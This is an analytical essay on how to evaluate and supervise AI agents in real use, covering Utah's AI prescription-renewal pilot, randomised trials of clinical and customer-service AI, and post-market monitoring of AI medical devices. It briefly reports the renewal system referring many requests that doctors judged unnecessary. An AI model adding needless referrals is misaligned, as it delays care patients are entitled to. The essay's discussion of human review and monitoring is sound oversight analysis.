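In May, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

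Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If the AI recommended 180 renewals, the first doctor would have questioned about 16, and about five would have satisfied neither doctor. Five failures in 180 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

The review method also biased the 97% figure upward. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If a second doctor had also questioned 9% of the renewals that the first accepted, both doctors would have accepted only about 83% of all renewals.

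A more basic limitation is that doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. They could notice a dangerous combination of drugs in an interview, but not a condition the patient forgot to mention. The state says the reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible standard, but doctors who read the same incomplete interview can all miss the same problem. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though an outside evaluation has begun.

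The system seems to err towards caution. Doctors considered 31% of its referrals unnecessary, and these made up about 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would give patients quicker access, but it would also change the agent the doctors reviewed. The newly approved borderline cases would have the least evidence behind them, so Doctronic should at least replay the earlier cases and return to advance review for the kinds of request affected.

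About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The absence of incidents is reassuring about the supervised service, but it is weak evidence about what the system would do alone, because a doctor had authorised every prescription.

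The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The agreement's measures for advancing to the next phase cover concordance, referrals and successful transmission, which are evidence of technical performance and analytical validity. The system could therefore gain autonomy before anyone knows whether it reduces the number of days patients spend without medicine.

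Fortune reported in January that the company hoped to serve tens of thousands of patients in the first year. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

### The dispute over renewals

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it went live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that each refill requires a fresh judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, which addressed the concern about current patients but not the objection to the later phases.

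Other critics focused on the evidence. The American College of Physicians wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the physician Eric Bressman said Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Drug Topics (2026) carried the objection that the system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure a patient's blood pressure. An agent might therefore correctly find no reason to stop lisinopril but keep renewing a dose that isn't working.

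TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when an error injures a patient. The state has since clarified liability in the terms. Mello also warned that vendors may make large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. She is on the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

The best reply to the critics is that automated renewals should be compared with current practice. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so a careful automated interview could be an improvement. PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, describes in *Clinical AI* (2026) a workshop where participants also wanted developers to compare autonomous tools with the care patients now receive, which for some is none. This is a good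 reason not to demand perfection, but the comparison requires measuring how often ordinary clinics renew prescriptions wrongly, and the pilot's published results don't include that figure.

In response to safety concerns, the state removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and set up a joint working group with the medical board. It also expanded the wider programme in October 2026, adding pilots for first acne prescriptions, refills, and pelvic-floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A first prescription is a harder case than a renewal because no clinician has already chosen the drug, and results from Doctronic's pilot are little help in judging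 it.

### Pilots in finance

In 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched AI Live Testing, a scheme for firms that are ready, or nearly ready, to use an AI system in the market. The firms work with the regulator and its technical partner, the testing company Advai, on how to assess and monitor the system. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. The announcement described the intended uses in general terms and gave no case counts or error rates, so it isn't evidence that any of the systems works.

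Payments companies have published larger but unverified numbers. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and that repeat enquiries had dropped 25%. The announcement included no error rate and no method that an outsider could check. Repeat enquiries would fall if the assistant solved more problems, but also if frustrated customers stopped asking.

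A useful report on a dispute agent's pilot would give the number of claims of each type, the share of the agent's decisions that staff changed, and the share that a blinded expert found wrong. It would also include follow-up on customers whose claims were refused and who did not appeal.

A bank can limit a pilot by restricting its agent to claims below $50, which caps the loss from each error. But thieves have little reason to study an agent that pays out so little, so the pilot may look safe until the bank raises the limit. The bank should therefore treat each increase as a new test.

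### Borrowing the phases of clinical trials

In 2025, You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues proposed that health systems introduce AI in four phases modelled on drug trials. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes the proposal with examples.

| Phase | In a drug trial | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | A few people take the drug | The system runs on past records or silently, with no influence on care |
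| 2. Efficacy | Hundreds take it, and researchers look for benefit and side effects | It runs on live data in the background, for example predicting emergency admissions with the results hidden from staff |
| 3. Effectiveness | A larger group, compared with standard care | Several clinics use it, for example to draft notes that clinicians edit, and compare it with current practice |
| 4. Monitoring | Surveillance of thousands of users | Staff watch for harm, bias and drift, and update or withdraw the system |

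The proposal gives hospitals a familiar sequence of steps and applies to software that is not a medical device, which would include many clerical agents. Its first two phases are safer than a drug's because hardly any patients are exposed to the system's decisions. But this also means an agent could reach phase 3 without ever having sent a real prescription, whereas a drug gets there after hundreds of people have taken it. In the proposal's phase 3 examples, a clinician edits the AI-written notes before they enter the record, so these examples don't test an agent acting directly either. An agent needs an extra phase in which it acts on a few real cases, with someone ready to reverse each action. Utah's second phase resembles this, but 1,000 patients is a large group to start with, and its reviews may come after a patient has taken the medicine.

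Drug trials also have a protocol that fixes in advance what counts as success. The four phases include setting thresholds for monitoring, but Anbil and Khot give no values. Before the pilot, a clinic could decide that the renewal agent may act alone only after about 3,000 drafts without a dangerous error, enough to put the rate of such errors below one in 1,000. The clinic should assess the drafts before anyone corrects them and count them separately for groups of drugs with different risks. It would also need a limit on missed referrals, judgements from doctors whom the vendor doesn't pay, and enough follow-up to see whether patients ran out of medicine.

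Unlike a drug, an agent can change during its trials, because the supplier may replace its model. The clinic therefore needs a rule for returning an agent to an earlier phase as well as for advancing it. An agent with a new model could go back to replay and a short silent run, then to drafts that need approval, before it regains permission to act. One serious error that the agent could repeat should be enough to send it back a phase, even if its average performance still meets the target.

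### Human approval as volume grows

A supervised pilot measures the agent and its reviewers together. If the agent makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of drafts and reviewers catch 80% of those, mistakes reach 0.4% of patients. If the clinic then removes the reviewers, the rate rises to 2%, even though the agent hasn't changed. A clinic that records only the final prescriptions can't predict this increase.

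The 80% is unlikely to stay constant either. At two minutes each, 200 drafts take a clinician nearly seven hours. Reviewing 2,000 drafts a day would take about 67 hours, or eight or nine clinicians doing nothing else. Clinicians would be tempted to cut each review to 20 seconds, which is enough to read the drug and dose but not to look for a missing letter. Oskowitz hopes that AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today, which would be impossible if they kept reviewing every case with the same care.

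Reviewing also gets harder as agents improve, because errors become rarer. With a 2% error rate, someone who reads 200 drafts a day sees about four mistakes a day. At 0.1%, the same person sees about one a week, or one in every 1,000 drafts. An approval rate close to 100% could mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading the drafts. The clinic can tell which by tracking how many planted errors the reviewers catch as volume rises.

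Reviewing only a sample of cases takes less work but can miss dangerous errors. Suppose Doctronic's system reached its final phase and renewed 30,000 prescriptions, 30 of them dangerously. A review of a random 5% would miss all 30 about a fifth of the time, and a review of 10% would miss them about 4% of the time. If only three renewals shared a fault, such as ignoring one drug interaction, a 10% sample would miss all three 73% of the time. Even when the sample included a dangerous renewal, the reviewer might overlook it, or find it after the patient had taken the tablets.

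A clinic can make better use of its reviewers by choosing cases by risk. It could require approval for every blood thinner renewal, every renewal for a patient with kidney disease and every first renewal after a hospital stay, and review a random sample of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because the risk rules cover only dangers that somebody has already recognised. For the dispute agent, a bank could require approval for large refunds and for refusals to customers who seem to be in financial difficulty, including refusals the customer doesn't appeal.

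## Controlled trials of effects on patients, staff and customers

A pilot shows what happened to the people an agent served, but not what would have happened without it. Suppose the clinic's patients went without medicine for an average of five days in the year before the renewal agent started work, and three days afterward. The agent may have helped, but the pharmacy may also have extended its hours, or the clinic may have given the agent only the simple requests. A comparison group of similar requests that staff handled in the same months would rule out both explanations.

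Google's conversational system AMIE took histories from patients at a primary-care clinic and suggested possible diagnoses, while people supervised in real time. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that the supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. A clinic can evidently run such a service, but the study doesn't show whether patients got better care than usual. The researchers call for larger comparative studies.

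### Designs and measures

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the agent at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians or whole sites. They can also randomise start dates, so that every clinic gets the agent eventually and the clinics still waiting are the comparison group.

Randomising individual patients requires the fewest people, but it can give biased results if the agent also affects the comparison group. If the renewal agent fills the clinic's blood-test appointments with its own patients, the patients handled by staff wait longer too, and the trial underestimates the harm. Randomising whole clinics avoids this, but patients at the same clinic resemble each other, so each adds less information and the trial has to be larger.

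Researchers can use a quasi-experiment when nobody randomises but a company's own rules create two comparable groups. A lender might give debts up to a certain sum to an AI caller and larger debts to staff. Debts just below and just above the limit should otherwise be alike, so researchers can attribute a jump in repayment at the limit to the change of caller. The study fails if something else also changes at the limit.

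The result also depends on what the comparison group gets. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a series of randomised experiments at an online retailer. In one, with 44,614 consumers, some reached an AI agent and the others got an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable. In another, with about 30,000 consumers, the alternative was a human agent. The first experiment can show only whether the AI is better than no service, so a bank that wants to replace its disputes staff needs an experiment like the second.

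Researchers must also choose between measuring processes, such as error rates or the length of a consultation, and outcomes, such as patients' health or financial losses. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that changes in process measures are easier to attribute to the model, while death rates matter more but depend on many other things. Trials that use process measures can also be smaller, because errors are much more common than deaths.

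### The published trials

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes and warns of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study, tested whether chatbots help the public to judge symptoms. In China, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews hospital patients and writes a report for the specialist they are about to see.

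Two commercial studies are closer to the dispute agent's work. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent served customers of Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), AI callers pressed late borrowers to repay a Chinese consumer lender.

| Study | Advice or action | Who or what the researchers or company assigned | Size | Comparison |
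|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Advice to clinicians | Clinicians | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | The same record system without the tool |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Advice to clinicians | Clinicians, at random | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians | The same record system without the tool |
| Bean and colleagues | Advice to the public | Participants, at random | 1,298 adults | Any source they would normally use |
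| Tao and colleagues | Talked to patients alone; a doctor decided on care | Patients, at random | 2,069 patients, 111 specialists | A report giving only age and sex |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent that resolved requests under supervision | Workers, at random | 680,676 chats, 647 workers | Workers without the agent |
| Choi and colleagues | Talked to borrowers alone | Overdue debts, at random | A tenth of larger new overdue debts each month | Human callers |

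Only the Alibaba system was clearly an agent that carried out tasks. In medicine, the nearest equivalent is a voice system that adjusted insulin doses and, according to Stanford Health Care, brought patients to the right dose sooner than standard care did. Navarese, Koolaji and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot trial with only 60 heart-failure patients, in which non-medical staff used an AI assistant to guide drug treatment. After 12 weeks, their patients were on better-adjusted medicines than patients treated by doctors or nurses. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, a review, concludes that prospective studies have not yet confirmed the clinical efficacy of most of these systems.

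The word "randomised" can also make the evidence sound stronger than it is. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a randomised, blinded comparison of AMIE with 21 doctors, but the 100 cases were invented. Google Research's *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five AI interviewers. This design can show which interviewer is best, but not whether any improves on ordinary care. Google has announced a nationwide randomised study of conversational AI in virtual care with the company Included Health, but appears to have published no results yet.

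### Ignored alerts

AI Consult marks each part of a clinician's notes green, yellow or red, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. In the first Penda study, independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The reductions were larger when language models did the same review, which is another reason to check model graders against people. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

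The randomised trial measured treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

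One reason better paperwork didn't clearly improve patients' health is that clinicians often disregarded the alerts. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these responses unjustified. Testing only the model's advice would have produced a high score without showing how often clinicians disregarded it.

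An agent acting by itself would not ignore the good advice, but it would also carry out the 4% that the experts judged unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, which a clinician can now reject. It is therefore too early to conclude that the clinic should let the model act by itself.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners aimed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% would take about 50,000 patients, with the same allowance for similarity among each clinician's patients. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate of more than 100,000 for rare events such as death or hospital admission. Most primary-care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for any tool to show an effect in two weeks.

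### Missing information and over-reliance

Bean and colleagues gave each participant a written medical scenario and asked which conditions might explain it and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model. The fourth group used whatever they liked, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%. The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do, and most people chose wrongly.

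The transcripts show that knowledge was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time in conversations with participants, partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. On average, a model offered 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were right, while participants' final lists were right 39% of the time. One participant mentioned how confident the AI seemed as a reason for trusting its answer.

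Neither exam questions nor simulated participants predicted these results. On licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the participants, it named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and its performance on each scenario was unrelated to that of real people. This is a serious problem for most tests of agents, which use simulated customers and patients. However, the participants in this trial weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or be too frightened to.

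The renewal agent can look up a dose or a potassium result, so it depends less on what the patient chooses to type. It still depends on her to report side effects, a possible pregnancy or tablets bought elsewhere. One remedy is to have the system lead the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with one that took people through set steps before a doctor's appointment. Both used the same Google model and differed only in their instructions. After the conversation, 74% of the guided group felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% of the others.

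This trial lost most of the 5,960 people it randomised. It analysed conversations with 802 of them and has survey answers for only 460 conversations. It tested only advice and did not measure effects on health. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations were not significantly correlated with patients' ratings, so a developer can't replace asking patients with expert review.

Over-reliance is the opposite problem to ignored alerts. Tao and colleagues looked for it by testing whether a program could distinguish the notes of doctors who had read PreA's report from the notes of doctors who hadn't. The program did little better than chance, which they took as strong evidence that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. The evidence is weaker than that because the chatbot's reports openly conflicted with the doctors' notes in only 3% to 6% of cases, so the doctors had few visible opportunities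 to reject a bad suggestion. Planted errors, like those a clinic can use to check its reviewers, would be a stricter test.

### Changed workload

PreA shortened the average consultation from 4.4 to 3.1 minutes. Doctors spent slightly longer reading its reports than the bare ones in the comparison group, so the net reduction in doctors' time was about 1.1 minutes per patient. But patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot first, which raised the total time they spent answering questions from 4.4 to 6.7 minutes. They still rated communication with the doctor more highly. The trial's main measures do not show whether the shorter consultations were as good for patients' health.

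At Alibaba, an AI agent handled customers' standard requests while a human worker watched and could take over. The same worker handled more complicated chats alone. Over the 17-day experiment, standard chats became 17% shorter for workers with the agent. Customers were about as likely as before to contact the company again about the same problem, but they rated the standard chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings for the complicated chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers could give them more attention. The average rating across all chats did not change significantly, so finding both effects required measuring the two kinds of chat separately.

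The agent resolved 35% of its chats with no human help. Wang and colleagues matched these with similar chats handled by people and found no significant difference in repeat contacts, but the agent's chats were rated 0.86 points lower. A benchmark that measures only task completion would have counted most of these chats as successes.

Human takeover worked well when the agent met a request it could not handle, although the chats took longer. It worked badly when a monitoring program called in the worker because the customer was already frustrated. Those chats took 41% longer than matched human chats, led to more repeat contacts and scored 0.93 points lower. The workers wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation, and recommend earlier takeover.

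These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because the chats that went wrong were not chosen at random. The researchers could match customers by history and type of problem, but could not know which customers in the comparison group would also have lost their temper with an agent. Pay may also have affected the results, since workers could earn a quality bonus on complicated chats, whereas the paper describes pay for standard chats as depending on volume. For the dispute agent, the safer lesson is that a bank should test both whether staff can take over and when they do.

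### Effects on money

Choi and colleagues had data on what borrowers paid over the following year, a rarer kind of evidence. Each month, the lender randomly selected a tenth of its larger new overdue debts. AI callers handled half of these for the first five days and then passed them to people, while human callers handled the other half throughout.

By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected less than human callers, a gap equal to 12% of the overdue balance. After human callers took over, the gap fell to 2% by day 10 and 0.8% by day 30, but it barely shrank after that. A year later, borrowers first called by an AI had still repaid slightly less, and they were one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each later payment. When an inexperienced person made the first call instead, the shortfall disappeared within days.

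The gap probably arises because people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. In the first conversation, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Human callers also rang nearly once more per day, which explains part of the overall gap. AI callers kept the lender's smallest debts permanently, which provides a quasi-experiment. For those debts, the gap was about 9% of the balance after a month and still about 5% after a year.

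The callers date from around 2021, and current voice systems are much more fluent, but fluency may not make a promise feel more binding. Only a new trial could settle that. The trial also measured success from the lender's side, so a borrower who pays the lender with next week's rent counts as a good result.

AI did better in debt collection when it did not make the calls itself. In a Dutch randomised experiment described by Zhou and Wang (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection*, an algorithm's decisions about calls led to higher repayments with fewer calls than human officers' decisions did. A bank could divide the work on disputes in a similar way, letting an agent gather the evidence and leaving any refusal to a person, then test whether that works better than an agent or a person alone.

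### Why companies publish so little

Companies with millions of customers can run experiments much more cheaply than hospitals, because they already record every chat and payment. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, 21 months before the paper appeared. It had done the same with an earlier assistant for customer-service staff after a trial with 5,940 new workers, which *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes.

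It also had little to gain from one. Competitors can learn what works from a good result, and a bad one can upset customers or give them grounds for a complaint. The lender in the debt study let researchers use its data but remains unnamed. Firms have an extra reason to keep fraud-control experiments secret, since the details would help thieves. The published studies are therefore probably skewed towards good results, though unwelcome ones are sometimes published, as in the debt study.

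Vendors have a stronger motive to publish favourable results. In *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, Jeunen and Wheeler (2025) tested software that decides when and how to message users of a tax-filing app. Both work for Aampe, which makes the software. Among 6.4 million users, its messages led to 21% fewer unsubscriptions than messages sent under the old rules, and people filed earlier, but by the deadline both groups had filed at about the same rate. The experiment did not measure whether anyone filed a more accurate return or paid the right tax.

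### Trials that outlast the model

The usual objection to trials is that the model will be obsolete before the results arrive. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and published in February 2026. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and was published in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their result is "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a full trial of every new version financially and practically unfeasible.

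The objection holds for results that depend mainly on the model's ability, but it is weaker where the problem is how people and the model interact. The models in the Oxford-led trial named a relevant condition 95% of the time when working alone, so a more capable model could improve little on that measure, though it might ask better questions. Clinicians at Penda disregarded advice that was mostly sound, and better advice would not necessarily have changed that.

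A trial could test the protocol instead of one version of the model. It would randomise clinics to a complete way of working, including the permitted drugs, the referral rules, the staff's role and the tests that each new model must pass before it goes live. The result would cover the whole arrangement, including updates. Penda's tool suits such a trial because its designers made the model easy to replace. But the result would be an average over versions. If the third of four models did harm, the average could hide it, so the clinic would still depend on its tests before each update.

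Another approach is to keep the trial running. Medical researchers already use platform trials, which *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes as organised around a disease, with one master protocol that lets researchers add treatments as they appear. Similarly, the Chinese lender randomly assigned debts to the old and new AI callers at each of five upgrades. One upgrade raised collections in the first five days by three percentage points, but human callers then collected three points less on the sixth day because the easier borrowers had already paid. The better model brought in almost no extra money overall, which no test of the model alone would have revealed.

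*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a larger trial, which randomised visitors on 100 shopping sites for 153 days. Some visitors got no agent, some got one of two AI agents and, on 20 of the sites, some got human chat. Both agents used the same tools and interface, so comparing them isolates the effect of the model. A bank could keep a permanent comparison group for disputes, provided it keeps enough trained staff to handle that group's claims.

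*Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput* (2026) finds that delayed outcomes can make continuing trials substantially less efficient, particularly when patients join quickly. If a supplier replaces the renewal agent's model every four months and the outcome takes three months to appear, then when each new version arrives, the clinic has complete results only for patients who joined in the previous version's first month.

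Nercessian and colleagues propose saving time in trials of models that flag high-risk patients by reusing data from earlier trials. Where the old and new models flag the same patient, the earlier trial already shows what happens to such patients, so researchers mainly need to recruit those whom only the new model flags. In simulated breast-screening trials, this cut recruitment by 47%. The patient population, the treatment and the way clinicians respond must be the same in both trials, and the models must agree often enough. In the pairs of models the researchers examined, the overlap between the highest-risk groups ranged from 2.5% to 65%.

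The method would be harder to apply to an agent. Two versions of the renewal agent might both send 30 days of lisinopril, but if one explains the blood test badly, fewer patients will turn up for it. The clinic could reuse old results only where the tool calls, the messages and the later steps were all similar enough to have the same effect.

A third reply is to reserve trials for high-stakes actions. Testing an agent that renews blood thinners or refuses large claims is more worthwhile than testing one that changes bank customers' addresses, since a bank can correct a wrong address quickly if its checks catch it. But the worst harms from high-stakes actions are usually rare. If a serious bleed affects 1 in 1,000 patients under current care, a trial needs about 47,000 individually randomised patients for an 80% chance of detecting that an agent has doubled the risk. A much smaller trial can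 show whether patients spend less time without their tablets, but that result wouldn't prove that the agent is safe.

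## What monitoring after release detects and misses

A harm too rare to show up in a trial may appear once an agent has handled hundreds of thousands of cases, but someone has to notice it and connect it to the agent. Regulators rely on post-market surveillance to catch such harms, which means collecting and reviewing performance data and harm reports after a product's release. For medical software, much of this surveillance starts with a complaint.

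### From a complaint to a recall

Suppose a program that flags brain bleeds on scans misses one at a US hospital. For the error to be reported, a doctor who later finds the bleed has to suspect the program and tell the hospital or the manufacturer. If the hospital has reason to think the program contributed to a patient's death, it must tell both the manufacturer and the FDA within ten working days. For a serious injury, it normally has to tell only the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can also report the error to the FDA, but they aren't required to.

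The manufacturer then investigates, perhaps by running the same scan through the same version of the software. It has 30 days to tell the FDA about any death or serious injury its device may have caused or contributed to, and about any malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. If preventing serious harm to the public requires prompt action, it has five working days. The reports enter a public database called MAUDE, where the FDA and outside researchers can look for patterns.

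A manufacturer that finds a fault can correct it, for example with a software update, or take the product off the market. The FDA may class either step as a recall, so a hospital might keep using a recalled program without interruption. In Europe, manufacturers also issue field safety notices, which national regulators publish.

### Counts of reports and recalls

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events involving medical devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. They aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may just report problems more diligently. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate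 an error rate from the reports. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

Manufacturers classed 91% of the reports as malfunctions and 9% as injuries. They classed only two as deaths, and in both cases the family had not blamed the device. No report gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general.

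*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching report in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse-event reports, and no European safety notice. Someone who followed only those sources would apparently have had no warning of about half the recalls. The researchers searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports or notices, and some manufacturers may have found faults in their own tests before anyone complained.

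*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices. Of these reports, 16% involved harm and 4% near misses. The review found no reliable estimate of how often such devices harm patients. Even less evidence is available for agents. In 2026, the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI.

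### Wrong advice from a working device

The reporting rules developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. When an implant breaks, a surgeon can see the break, remove the part and send it to the manufacturer. But software can give bad advice even when it works as designed.

Babic and colleagues describe a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease he turns out not to have. The estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be free of the disease. If the program gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but reports about single patients can't reveal this. Somebody has to compare all 100 results. Doctors may also ignore a program they find useless, and they have no reason to report doing so. According to MedTech Dive, Andrea Downing, a patients' advocate, told the FDA that misfiring devices cause extra visits,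 extra tests and confusion, which rarely appear in the usual measures.

Harm from the renewal agent could look just as routine. The agent could overlook the kidney specialist's letter and renew lisinopril, and every tool call would still succeed. If the patient arrives at an emergency department six weeks later with high potassium, the doctor sees a known side effect of a common drug. She may not know that an agent renewed the prescription, and the agent's developer may never hear about the patient.

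### The sepsis model

Epic, whose record software many US hospitals use, supplied a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although it had no FDA clearance and little independent evidence behind it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al.) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

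The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

Complaints from individual doctors could hardly have produced these figures, because the researchers needed to know which patients developed sepsis, including those for whom the model gave no alert. They also needed a hospital willing to let them publish an unfavorable result about its supplier.

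The news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2024, another Michigan group found that the original model did much worse when they counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from the doctors' actions, such as ordering a blood culture. Monitoring could similarly overstate an agent's performance if it counts a clinician's correction as the agent's success.

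### Monitoring methods for agents

A clinic can monitor an agent much more closely than the FDA can monitor a scan-reading program, because the agent leaves a record of every case. The cheapest method is to periodically rerun a fixed set of test cases. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether nightly runs would be enough to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model.

A nightly test detects large changes well. If the renewal clinic uses 300 test requests and the new model fails 5% of them, the clinic will see about 15 failures the next morning. But if the error rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, the average number of failures rises only from 1.5 to 3, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance on any one night. Comparing the traces may give an earlier clue. If the agent opens records in a different order on most of the test cases, someone has probably changed the model, even if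 every prescription is still correct.

The clinic's contract can require the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version available while the clinic tests the new one. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked about both contracts and technical controls for this purpose.

Fixed test cases can't reveal a change in the patients, so drift is measured in the live requests. If the clinic takes over the care of a nursing home's residents, the agent will handle requests for older patients with weaker kidneys. Babic and colleagues call this kind of change in the mix of cases "covariate shift". If new medical advice requires a potassium test every six months instead of every twelve, the patients are the same but the right action has changed, which is called "concept drift". Drift led the Michigan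 hospital to switch off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising too many false alarms.

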